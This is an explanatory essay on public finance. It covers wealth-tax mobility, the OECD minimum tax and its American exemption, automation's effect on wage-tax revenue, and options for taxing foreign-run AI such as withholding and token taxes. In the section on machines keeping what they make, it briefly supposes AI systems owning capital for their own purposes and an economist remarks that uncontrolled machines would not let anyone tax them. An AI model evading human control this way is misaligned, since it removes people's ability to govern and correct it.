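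Suppose 100 equally rich people pay a wealth tax of 1 per cent, and two of them leave when the government doubles the rate. The other 98 pay twice as much, so revenue from the tax rises by 96 per cent. The government also loses the other taxes the two paid, but the increase loses money overall only if each of them paid more than 48 times as much in other taxes as in the original wealth tax.

Marius Brülhart and colleagues found a far larger response in Switzerland, where each canton sets its own wealth tax. In cantons that changed their rates, a cut of one percentage point raised the wealth people declared by at least 43 per cent after six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving and a fifth from higher house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so the researchers suspected that people had been declaring less than they owned. Swiss taxpayers fill in the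 figure themselves, and banks do not report their Swiss customers' wealth to the tax office.

Moving therefore accounts for about 10 of the 43 percentage points, which is still several times the Scandinavian figure. A surgeon in Switzerland can move to a canton with lower taxes and keep her job, her friends and her passport. In the terms of *The Sovereign Individual*, it is easy to leave a canton but still hard to leave a country. Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, cites Brülhart and colleagues for a much milder response in his economic simulation, where a 1 per cent wealth tax shrinks declared wealth by less than 1 per cent. This probably makes such taxes appear to raise more revenue than they would in a country with weak reporting.

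High earners seem fairly settled even where moving is easy. Cristobal Young and colleagues examined the tax returns of every American who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4 per cent of these high earners moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the general population. Many high earners are middle-aged, married and dependent on local business contacts.

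Special tax rates for foreigners work much better. In 1991 Denmark began to let highly paid newcomers pay a low flat rate for up to three years. Kleven and colleagues found that the number of foreigners who earned enough to qualify doubled relative to the number who earned slightly too little. Tax competition for people already moving between countries can be fierce even when few residents leave because of taxes.

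### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed to limit tax competition for companies. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, the rules apply to multinationals with revenue above €750 million and require them to pay tax of at least 15 per cent on their income in each country where they operate.

In the earlier example, the drug company's subsidiary paid €4 million on €80 million of royalties, or 5 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, the group must pay another €8 million. The subsidiary's country has the first right to collect this "top-up". If it doesn't, the parent company's country may, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. (The example ignores an exemption for some profit, which is proportional to local staff and buildings.) If a tax haven refuses to charge the top-up, the company still pays the €8 million,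 but to another government.

The drug company's tax bill rises from €10 million to €18 million, still well below the €30 million it would owe if it left its profits at home. The minimum tax therefore makes profit shifting less rewarding but does not end it.

Most of the top-up tax also goes to low-tax countries rather than to the countries that lost the profits. Ireland expects its 15 per cent rate to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls too, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave, according to Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). Speck asks whether this is a success or the start of a new competition through tax incentives and looser regulation. A haven could collect the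 tax and return some of it to companies as grants.

The long fall in the worldwide average tax rate had ended by about 2019, two years before the agreement that some people credit with ending it. RegFollower (2024) reports the OECD's suggestion that anticipation of the minimum by companies and governments may have helped, but something else must also have contributed.

### The American exemption

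President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, objecting that it gave other countries power over American income, and his administration threatened to retaliate against governments that applied the top-ups. The G7 countries conceded the main point that June. On 5 January 2026, the wider group of countries behind the minimum tax agreed to a "side-by-side" deal (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). Other countries can no longer collect top-ups on profits that an American group books in a third country, officially because American law already taxes those profits heavily enough.

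Under the exemption, American groups must still pay a top-up to the country where they book the profit, if that country charges one, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. Bermuda can therefore tax an American company's Bermudan profits, but if it chooses not to, France cannot collect the top-up instead. The exemption covers financial years from 2026. American groups remain fully liable for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power*.

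American groups are nearly a quarter of those covered by the minimum tax, but Wier and Zucman attribute about half of all profit shifting to them. The deal also weakens the threat that made havens charge the top-up, because if a haven abolished it, France could no longer collect the money from an American company instead. The United States would still apply its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but American law lets a company use taxes it paid in high-tax countries to reduce what it owes on profits booked in a haven.

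Optimists point out that governments that used to undercut one another on tax now share bank data and have agreed on a minimum tax, which survived the United States' withdrawal. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, called the January deal among 147 countries and territories a landmark in tax cooperation. Pessimists object that the United States was strong enough to refuse the rule, which still binds everyone else. Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, thinks the deal "waters down and preserves" the minimum tax.

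The pessimists are right that the United States sets the terms. Countries gave up bank secrecy after it threatened foreign banks, and governments retreated on the minimum tax when it threatened them. But Davidson and Rees-Mogg described a future in which no government can tax a company's profits, whereas a small country that cannot tax an American multinational is constrained more by another state than by technology.

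Some governments have turned to taxing digital companies' local revenue unilaterally, and many are negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, where poorer countries have more votes than at the OECD. According to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*, some governments want the convention to require members to rewrite existing tax treaties to match it. The Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) puts the possible gain from the talks at $394 billion and criticises the EU and Britain for resisting a change that would benefit them most.

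## What happens to public revenue when machines replace taxed workers?

Governments kept their revenue through the first decades of the internet mostly by taxing wages and spending, which are hard to move abroad. Automation could shrink the wage tax base even if no person or company leaves the country.

Revenue from a wage tax, as a share of national income, equals the average tax rate multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. With a tax rate of 40 per cent and a labour share of 60 per cent, the tax raises 24 per cent of national income. If the labour share falls to 20 per cent, the same rate raises only 8 per cent, and raising 24 per cent again would require a tax rate of 120 per cent.

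These are shares of output, and output would probably be growing. If machines tripled the size of the economy while labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent, total wages would stay the same, and so would revenue from the tax. The government's costs would probably rise, because it would have more people without work to support, and voters in an economy three times as rich would expect better hospitals. Korinek (2020) summed up the dilemma in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*: "as the need for taxation rises, the ease of taxation declines".

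### The ceiling on a labour tax

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax could ever raise. They start from a standard formula for output,

Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ,

where K is capital such as machines, buildings and software, L is labour, A is productivity and a is capital's share of income. The labour share is then 1 − a. People work less when they keep less of their pay, so at a tax rate of t the amount of work is proportional to (1 − t)ᵉ, where e measures how strongly they respond.

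Revenue is t(1 − a)Y. A higher rate takes a bigger slice of wages but reduces work, and therefore output. With the capital stock held constant, revenue varies with t(1 − t)ᵉ⁽¹⁻ᵃ⁾, which is largest when

t = 1 / (1 + e(1 − a)).

At that rate, the tax raises this share of output:

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a)).

If e = 0.5, people work about half a per cent less when their take-home pay per hour falls by 1 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, a tax on wages can then raise at most 46 per cent of output, at a rate of 77 per cent. With a labour share of 20 per cent, the maximum is 18 per cent of output, at a rate of 91 per cent. With a labour share of 5 per cent, even a 98 per cent tax raises less than 5 per cent of output. As the labour share shrinks, the rate that raises the most revenue approaches 100 per cent, because discouraging work reduces output less, but revenue still falls towards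 zero because the tax cannot take more than total wages.

A sensible government would stay well below these ceilings. At a rate of 77 per cent, people in the first example would work about half as much as they would untaxed, and output would be about a third smaller. The ceiling may also be lower in practice. Korinek pointed out in 2020 that AI could push wages down to the cost of food and shelter, and workers on such wages would have nothing left to tax.

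### Why consumption taxes take over

People who live off capital still buy things. With a 25 per cent sales tax, €100 buys €80 of goods and pays €20 of tax, and a 20 per cent income tax would also leave €80 for goods. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate c is equivalent to a tax of c/(1 + c) on wages plus a one-off tax at the same rate on the wealth people already own. A consumption tax therefore reaches spending whether the money came from a salary, a dividend or an inheritance.

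A constant consumption tax also doesn't reduce the reward for saving, because a person who waits ten years to spend pays the same rate as one who spends today. A tax on the returns to capital takes more from the person who waits. Korinek and Lockwood prove that in their model a government could replace any tax on ordinary returns to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off.

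Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to raise all its present tax revenue, about a quarter of output, from consumption alone. By comparison, Hungary's standard VAT rate is 27 per cent. Higher rates give people more reason to pay in cash, hide sales or do jobs themselves, and the damage from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the rate. Once a further increase would do too much damage, some tax on ordinary capital income becomes worthwhile. A sudden switch would also hurt pensioners, who paid income tax when they earned their savings and would pay tax again when they spent them.

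Korinek and Lockwood would tax economic rents heavily throughout. A rent is a return above what was needed to bring an investment or activity about, so taxing it doesn't discourage either. Land is the classic source, and they add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, unique datasets and monopoly profits. Rents are hard to tell apart from other returns. An AI company's huge profit may come from a monopoly, or it may be the return investors needed to justify a bet that usually fails.

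*Public finance in the age of AI* advises against taxing chips and robots used in production while humans remain the main consumers, because this would discourage investment. AI companies would welcome this advice, and Korinek, a co-author, has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. According to a disclosure in the Brookings Institution's edition, Anthropic had no input into the analysis. But the principle that governments should not tax the tools of production goes back to a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees.

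In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks the shift to consumption taxes would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear. He points out that most rich countries already have a VAT, and that American income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it already resembles a consumption tax. He worries more about what displaced workers would do all day, and would rather subsidise work than pay everyone a basic income. He is probably right that the shift would be easy in Europe, but the American federal government has no VAT, so it would have to create one or collect much more through an income tax whose main source is wages.

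### When the machines keep what they make

A consumption tax misses most of what the economy produces if humans consume little of it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider a later stage in which AI systems own all the capital and use its output for their own purposes. In a less exotic version, a few owners are so rich that they have bought everything they want and reinvest the rest. In either case, the government can raise revenue from this output only by taxing capital.

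Suppose that after the AI's own spending, each unit of capital becomes G units by the end of the year. The government takes a fraction t and gives it to people, and the rest is next year's capital. If the economy starts with capital K₀, people's consumption after n years is

t × (1 − t)ⁿ × Gⁿ⁺¹ × K₀.

This is like deciding how much to cut from a growing tree. A higher t gives people a larger slice every year, but of a tree that grows more slowly. Korinek and Lockwood assume that every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people, and that people value each year's well-being at a fraction β of the year before. Adding up all future years, the best rate is

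t = 1 − β.

This is the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of AI capital makes no difference. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes future people richer, so they need the extra less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The 4 per cent tax is closer to an annual wealth tax than to an income tax, because it applies to the whole stock of capital as well as to the year's gain. This makes it heavier than the rate suggests. If AI capital grows from $100 billion to $120 billion, the tax takes $4.8 billion, or nearly a quarter of the gain. If it grows only to $105 billion, the tax takes $4.2 billion of a $5 billion gain.

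The best tax rate also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Korinek and Lockwood consider a faster decline than in their main case more realistic. Future people, who will be rich anyway, then benefit less from waiting, so with growth of 20 per cent a year the best rate rises to about 11 per cent, which would take nearly two-thirds of the gain.

They also assume a single fixed tax rate, machines that never run short of land or energy, and an AI that cannot hide its capital or move it abroad. Weinzierl doubts the most basic assumption, that the state can still collect taxes. He argues that if humans control the machines, taxing capital is ordinary policy that most governments already follow, but if humans do not control them, he sees no reason why the machines would let anyone tax them.

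Today's corporate taxes would be poorly suited to taxing AI firms' surplus. They let companies deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, roughly to exempt ordinary returns from tax. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI firms that reinvest their surplus to show little taxable profit.

### A deficit equation for Europe

An economy without human labour is a long way from the present one. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model a much smaller step, using 2023 data for the European Union's 27 members. They write the government's deficit, before interest on its debt, as

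deficit = S − w × W − k × (1 − W) − c × (1 − S) − other.

Everything is a share of value added, which is national output before taxes on products. The EU's values are in brackets.

- S is the cost of public services such as schools, hospitals, administration and defence (18.3 per cent).
- W is the labour share (51.9 per cent), and w is the average tax rate on labour (37.0 per cent).
- The rest of income, 1 − W, goes to capital, which pays an average rate of k (19.6 per cent).
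- Private consumption is 1 − S, and c is the tax rate on it (also 19.6 per cent, by coincidence).
- "Other" is all remaining taxes minus all remaining spending, including pensions and cash benefits. Bastani and colleagues assume that it grows in step with the economy.

If labour's share of income falls by one point and capital's share rises by the same amount, the government loses 0.37 points of labour tax and gains 0.196 points of capital tax, so the deficit rises by about 0.17 points. The loss comes entirely from the gap between the two tax rates, so a country that taxed labour and capital equally would lose no revenue.

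In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Each switch initially cuts the cost of the task by a fifth. Nobody loses a job, because workers move to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 12 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent, but wages rise by only 2.8 per cent.

The effect on the budget depends on whether the government expands public services. In Bastani and colleagues' main case, it expands them as much as people would want if they were paying for them directly. In the alternative, it provides the same number of school places and operations as before. Putting their results into the equation gives the figures below.

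| € per €100 of value added | Before AI | After, services follow demand | After, services fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tax | 19.2 | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| Capital tax | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Consumption tax | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Cost of public services | 18.3 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Left for everything else | 26.3 | 25.5 | 27.9 |
| Change in deficit | | +0.87 | −1.54 |

When services follow demand, revenue from the three taxes still rises by about a tenth in money terms. But the economy grows faster, and the deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of value added. For comparison, the European Commission expects ageing to add 1.2 percentage points of GDP to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

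If public services stay fixed while AI enlarges the economy, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points, because the same schools and hospitals cost a smaller share of output. Private consumption grows by 17 per cent, but voters might not accept this if hospital waiting lists stayed just as long. Bastani and colleagues calculate that the EU could expand public services by 7.3 per cent without raising the deficit, but that a richer public would want an expansion of 11.3 per cent.

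### The rising relative cost of public services

In 1967 the economist William Baumol gave a reason to expect public services to become ever harder to afford. If machines double what a factory worker can produce, the worker's wage tends to rise. A teacher still teaches one class at a time, but the school must raise her pay too or lose her to the factory, so the cost of a lesson rises compared with the cost of manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

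In the European result, the cost of providing a unit of public services rises by 1.5 per cent relative to private goods, which adds only 0.09 points to the deficit. The rest of the increase comes from the shift of income from labour to capital. Bastani and colleagues may understate the problem, because they assume that demand for public services grows only in proportion to income. In the United States, health care has taken a growing share of spending as people have become richer.

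In the main case, automating public services makes the deficit slightly larger. The deficit rises by 0.83 points with no automation in the public sector and by 0.92 points with as much as in the private sector. The extra automation makes the economy larger, so people want more services, but the additional income all goes to lightly taxed capital. If the government instead keeps services fixed, automating them saves money. AI that helps a doctor treat more patients without taking tasks away from her reduces the deficit in either case.

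### Which European countries lose most

The deficit rises in all 27 countries when services follow demand, and falls in all of them when services stay fixed. The rise is 1.43 points in Slovakia, where labour is taxed at four times the rate of capital, and 0.41 points in Luxembourg. The size of a country's public sector is only weakly related to the rise.

| | Tax rate on labour (%) | Tax rate on capital (%) | Change in deficit, services follow demand | Change in deficit, services fixed |
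|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 38.3 | 9.2 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Ireland | 32.4 | 10.0 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Sweden | 37.5 | 14.9 | +1.10 | −1.65 |
| Germany | 36.0 | 18.5 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 39.0 | 27.4 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 30.2 | 23.1 | +0.42 | −2.53 |

The ranking is less reliable for countries with many self-employed people, because Bastani and colleagues count self-employment income as capital income. When they reclassify two-thirds of it as labour income, Greece's increase goes from being the second largest to the twenty-third largest.

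### What would overturn these results

New kinds of human work could keep labour's share of income from falling. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that the tax base is safe because displaced workers will find other jobs. Past data give this view some support. In *AI, Automation and Taxation*, Bastani and Waldenström (2024) found that labour received between 70 and 90 per cent of national income, after subtracting depreciation, in a sample of OECD countries in both 1995 and 2021. Its share fell in the United States but seems to have risen in France, Italy and Britain.

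However, finding other jobs is not enough. In the European model, the labour share falls even though everyone stays employed at a higher wage. The new work would have to be valuable enough for total wages to keep up with profits. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study by Price and Suresh (2026) for the research organisation RAND, estimates that the loss of American federal revenue would match that of a recession even if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay.

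Faster growth helps public finances only modestly. The Yale Budget Lab's John Iselin and Ryan Nunn modelled an American economy growing by 3.3 per cent a year as labour's share of income falls. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that this would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit. Growth tends to raise spending too. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a World Commerce Review column on four AI scenarios for the American budget, notes that federal spending has tended to keep pace with output. It also finds that greater inequality increases revenue, since people with high incomes pay higher tax rates. That effect would reverse if AI took over the best-paid office jobs, which Price and Suresh expect to hurt revenue most.

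Governments could also let pensions and benefits grow more slowly than the economy. These cost the EU 17.6 per cent of value added. In the main scenario, that share would fall by about 2 points if they rose only with prices, and by about 1.5 points if they rose with wages. Either saving would more than cover the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. But people who depend on benefits would see them rise by at most 2.8 per cent while the economy grew by 12 per cent, and any rise in unemployment would push the cost back up.

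Higher capital taxes could close the gap more directly. By the deficit equation, the EU would need to raise its average tax rate on capital from 19.6 to a little over 21 per cent. The same equation gives a rough estimate for a shock well beyond the range that Bastani and colleagues modelled. If labour's share fell from 52 to 10 per cent, the EU would lose about 15.5 points of labour tax and gain 8.2 points of capital tax. A capital tax rate of about 28 per cent would make up the difference, which is still below the 37 per cent rate that labour already pays.

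By this calculation, losing nearly all wages would not necessarily ruin a state that can tax capital as it now taxes labour. But this assumes that higher taxes would not discourage investment or drive it abroad, and that residents own the capital, so the profits stay in the country. Price and Suresh estimate that US corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour.

Price and Suresh also describe a case in which there would be little profit to tax. If competition forced AI companies to sell their services at about the cost of running them, other firms would have to cut their prices or close. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but wages and profits would fall in money terms, and so would the revenue from taxing them. The government would pay less for what it buys, but it would still owe the same amount on its existing debts.

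### The revenue data for 2026

American tax receipts show no sign so far that wages are giving way to profits. From October 2025 to May 2026, income and payroll taxes withheld from pay rose by 4 per cent from a year earlier, while corporate income tax receipts fell by 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). By August, total receipts were up 3 per cent and spending 4 per cent, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

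This is a weak test, because the figures include inflation and the effects of new tax laws, which could easily hide a slow decline in the labour share. The fall in corporate tax probably has more to do with legislation than with AI. When corporate receipts failed to grow in October 2025, a Treasury official blamed new tax breaks for companies, according to BusinessDay. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including the servers in data centres, in the year they buy it. Some of the lost revenue will come back later, when companies have less left to deduct. But as long as companies keep increasing their investment, the corporate tax will collect much less than its 21 per cent rate on any income that shifts from wages to profits.

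## Can a country tax AI that is owned and run abroad?

A government that taxed profits as heavily as wages could survive a large fall in wages if the profits stayed in the country. When a foreign company owns the AI, some of the income goes abroad, and the customer's government has to look for something else to tax.

### A hundred clerks and a foreign supplier

Suppose a haulage company in an EU country employs 100 clerks to handle invoices and customs forms. They cost €3 million a year, including social security contributions. The company replaces them with an AI service from a foreign supplier that charges €1 million a year. The country taxes labour costs at 37 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, close to the EU averages that Bastani and colleagues use. VAT is 20 per cent.

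The government loses €1.11 million in labour tax. The haulage company's profit rises by €2 million, which brings in €400,000 of corporate tax and leaves the government €710,000 short. Most of the shortfall arises because the government taxes profits more lightly than wages, not because the AI is foreign. If a domestic company had supplied the AI, and the whole fee had been profit, the government would have collected another €200,000 and still been €510,000 short.

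Could it make up the difference by taxing the fee?

VAT brings in nothing extra, because the haulage company owes €200,000 of VAT on the imported service but deducts the same amount from the VAT it collects from its own customers. If an insurer or a hospital bought the service, the government would keep the €200,000, because such organisations charge no VAT on most of what they sell and so cannot reclaim what they pay.

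Under a withholding tax, the customer holds back part of the payment and sends it to the tax office. A rate of 10 per cent on €1 million in payments would raise €100,000, but tax treaties often forbid such a tax. Many let a country tax a foreign company's ordinary business profits only if the company has an office or other fixed base there. Treaties that allow withholding on royalties commonly cap the rate between the low single digits and about 15 per cent, according to Wossnig.

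A digital services tax applies to the revenue a digital company earns from users or customers in the taxing country. At 3 per cent, it would raise €30,000. A token tax applies to the use of AI models and is charged on the units of text or data they process. If it came to 10 per cent of the bill, it would raise €100,000.

| € a year | Company keeps the savings | Customers get the savings |
|---|---|---|
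| Labour tax lost | −1,110,000 | −1,110,000 |
| Corporate tax on the haulage company | +400,000 | 0 |
| VAT on the fee, after deduction | 0 | 0 |
| Withholding tax, 10% | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Digital services tax, 3% | +30,000 | +30,000 |
| Token tax, 10% | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Still missing | −480,000 | −880,000 |

The table's assumptions favour the government. It applies three levies to the same fee, assumes that the supplier absorbs them all, and leaves out unemployment benefits. A single levy on the fee would have to be 71 per cent to close the €710,000 gap. If the supplier passed the levy on, the haulage company's taxable profit would fall, and the rate would have to be about 89 per cent. Even then the AI would cost €1.89 million, much less than the clerks, so the tax would not save their jobs.

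The second column shows what happens if competition forces the haulage company to cut its prices by €2 million. The company makes no extra profit and pays no extra corporate tax, but its customers can spend that money on other things. If they spend it all on services that local people provide, such as haircuts and childcare, the new wages bring in €740,000 of labour tax. The shortfall before any levies on the fee is then only €370,000, which is 37 per cent of the €1 million that goes abroad. If the customers are foreign, the government gets none of this labour tax.

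Taxing the foreign supplier's fee is therefore a poor way to recover the missing revenue. The haulage company buys the AI because it costs much less than the clerks, and two-thirds of the money that used to pay them goes to the company or its customers. If they are based in the country, the government can tax them in the usual ways.

### Why taxing mobile capital can backfire

If a small country that trades and invests freely taxes profits more heavily, the burden shifts to people and land that can't leave. Suppose investors can earn 5 per cent a year after tax anywhere in the world, and one small country taxes their returns at 20 per cent. An investment there now has to earn 6.25 per cent before tax to match that return, so investors take any project that would earn less to another country. Workers have fewer machines and produce less, and wages and land prices fall until the remaining investments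 earn 6.25 per cent. The investors still get 5 per cent after tax, while the people who can't leave also lose the benefit of the investments that never happened.

Real capital is less mobile than this. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch studied changes in German towns' business taxes over two decades and found that workers bore about half of the burden through lower wages. A very large economy also has more room to tax capital, because its taxes affect what investors can earn elsewhere.

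In Bastani and colleagues' model of the EU, automation's effect on the deficit depends partly on who owns the capital. The main results assume that residents own all of it, and the deficit rises if public services follow demand and falls if they stay fixed. In an extension, foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds. If each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit then rises by 2.9 per cent of value added, whether public services follow demand or stay fixed. The profits from the new machines go abroad, where they are subject to neither the consumption tax nor the capital tax, and residents gain only through slightly higher wages.

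If governments instead tax capital income where the machines are used, they recover most of the loss. The deficit then rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 points when they stay fixed. But Bastani and colleagues hold the return before tax constant, so this result depends on foreign investors accepting a lower return after tax. If investors insisted on 5 per cent after tax, some of the new machines would go elsewhere.

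A government can tax economic rents, which are returns above what the investor needed, without driving an AI service away. Suppose a foreign supplier spends €400,000 a year running the service for a haulage company and keeps €600,000 as rent. If the government takes €300,000 of that rent, the supplier still earns €300,000 by serving the company. It would earn nothing by refusing, and it cannot move the company to another country.

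This argument has two weak points. First, AI companies spend enormous sums on a model before selling any of its services, so they might build fewer models if every country taxed the surplus heavily. Second, if chips are scarce, a supplier that leaves one country can use the same chips to serve customers in another.

A tax on revenue is also not quite a tax on rent. If a service costs c to run and the government takes a fraction t of the price, the seller sets its price as if the cost were

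c / (1 − t).

A seller that has running costs of €400,000 and pays a 10 per cent tax on revenue sets its price as if those costs were about €444,000, so it will probably charge a little more. If the software costs almost nothing to run, the price hardly changes. But a seller that barely covers its costs could owe more in tax than it makes in profit.

### Wossnig's simulation

Wossnig built his simulation to find out which taxes fall on an AI company's rent. It follows 2,000 households, along with companies, a government and the rest of the world, over 600 periods, and records every payment by one of them as a receipt for another. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. The AI's owner charges more than the AI costs to run, and keeps a quarter of the value that office work adds as a licence fee. This fee comes to about 13 per cent of national output.

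In the first case, residents own the AI, as in the United States. The rent stays in the country but goes to shareholders, so wealth becomes more unequal. The richest tenth of households own about 47 per cent of the wealth, compared with 44 per cent when the owner is foreign. The government can reduce this inequality by taxing its own residents, and in the simulation a 5 per cent wealth tax removes the difference.

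In the second case, the country imports its AI, as Britain mostly does. Companies deduct the licence fees from their profits, so the country collects no corporate tax on them, and it can't impose a wealth tax on an owner who lives abroad. The owner uses the fees to buy shares in the country's companies and eventually holds about 69 per cent of the country's capital.

| Policy when the owner is foreign | Revenue from companies and AI (% of output) | Capital in foreign hands (%) |
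|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69 |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10% tax on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 |
| 30% withholding on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2 | 48 |

The robot tax is easy to collect, since robots work in the country, but it misses the AI rent. The 10 per cent tax on AI revenue raises 3.7 per cent of output, so the revenue it applies to must be worth 37 per cent of output, nearly three times the rent. The tax is equivalent to 28 per cent of the rent, which is why it raises about as much as the 30 per cent withholding tax. Real digital services taxes are far smaller. Britain's takes 2 per cent of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and would probably not cover a clerical AI service that businesses pay for.

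Wossnig then tested the effect of moving servers abroad, cutting the share of the AI's servers in the country from 100 to 20 per cent. Neither the AI revenue tax nor the withholding tax raised less money. He acknowledges that this follows from how he defined them, because they apply to income from local customers wherever the computers are. Still, it is useful for governments to know that a country doesn't need to attract data centres to tax AI.

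The two levies did lose money when the owner could change where it recorded the income, which is ordinary profit shifting. With several levies in force, revenue fell from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output as the owner got better at shifting profits. A tax on what customers pay should be harder to avoid than a tax on what the supplier reports, because the haulage company's own accounts show the payment. But a supplier could still bundle the AI with other software, or sell it to a multinational customer's subsidiary in a country without the tax.

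When Wossnig let the AI company respond to a tax on its rent by offering less, output fell to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Revenue kept rising with the tax rate up to 40 per cent, the highest rate he tested, so he rejects the claim that such a tax would destroy its own base. His evidence for this is weak because he capped how much damage the tax could do each period.

The simulation is better at ranking taxes than at forecasting amounts. Wossnig assumed the size of the rent, and noted in June 2026 that the leading AI companies were still losing money. The figure for foreign ownership follows largely from his assumption that the owner can spend its income only on the country's assets. When he instead let the owner take all of that income home as goods, foreign ownership fell to zero, although output was also about a quarter lower. The model leaves out treaties, trade retaliation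 and recessions caused by job losses. It also leaves out VAT, so it cannot be used to compare a tax on AI revenue with the general consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

### The case for taxing tokens

Many US proposals to tax AI depend on the companies or their buildings being in the country. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Virginia's new tax on data centres' electricity and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-off tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. Kenya or Portugal could not raise much from either tax. A tax on the use of AI would suit them better, because the users are there.

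Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and AI companies usually charge businesses by the token. Several Americans have proposed taxing tokens, according to Wossnig. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested adding 10 per cent to token bills and saving the money for displaced workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing the revenue from using models, rather than tokens, at 3 per cent.

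Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that token taxes would let countries without AI companies share in the gains, because the government would collect the tax where the customer is. They also think such taxes would be enforceable. Most AI companies run their models in large data centres, whose operators already record how much computing each customer uses. Those operators could check the number of tokens an AI company reports. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model or, as a last resort, make the company show auditors how its model works. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a reliable way to check token counts or set the standard amounts.

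Dave Friedman, whose criticism of Cuban's plan Wossnig reports, objects that a token is not a fixed unit. Each AI company decides how its models split text into tokens, so it could cut its tax by splitting the same text into fewer, longer pieces. Friedman also says that the price per token has been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, if a million tokens cost €10 and the tax on them was €1, a year later they would cost 5 cents and the tax would be twenty times the price.

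These are good objections to a fixed charge per token, but they don't apply to a percentage of the bill. If the haulage company pays €1 million, a 10 per cent tax is €100,000 however many tokens the supplier counted and whatever each one cost. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage, so their token tax is a sales tax on AI. This makes much of the auditing they propose unnecessary, since the tax office mainly needs to see the invoice.

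Friedman's other main objection, which the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey shares, is that taxing American AI companies would help their foreign competitors. This is a strong argument against a tax on companies based in the United States. A tax based on the customer's location avoids this problem, because an American and a Chinese supplier would owe the same tax on a sale to the haulage company. Such a tax also gives the supplier no reason to move its headquarters or servers.

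The sales tax would not reach a company that runs a free model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments register and monitor advanced chips to cover such cases, but that is a very intrusive way to collect a sales tax. The lost revenue might not matter much. If the haulage company spent €300,000 a year running its own model, its profit would rise by €2.7 million, and it would pay €540,000 in corporate tax instead of €400,000. Wossnig's simulation gives a similar result at the national level. As competition from free models eliminates the rent, foreign ownership falls towards zero, but a special tax on AI no longer raises any revenue.

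Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses, because taxes on the tools of production discourage investment. That reason is sound, but the exemption is the weakest part of their proposal, since the companies that replace clerks with AI are businesses. The tax would raise nothing from the haulage company and would fall mainly on people who pay for a chatbot at home.

### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

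Digital services taxes are the closest existing example of a tax on AI run from abroad. More than a dozen countries have one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). These taxes let a government tax a foreign company on its local customers even if the company's headquarters, servers and profits are all elsewhere. The company's own government may respond, as when Trump vowed a 100% tariff on countries that impose them.

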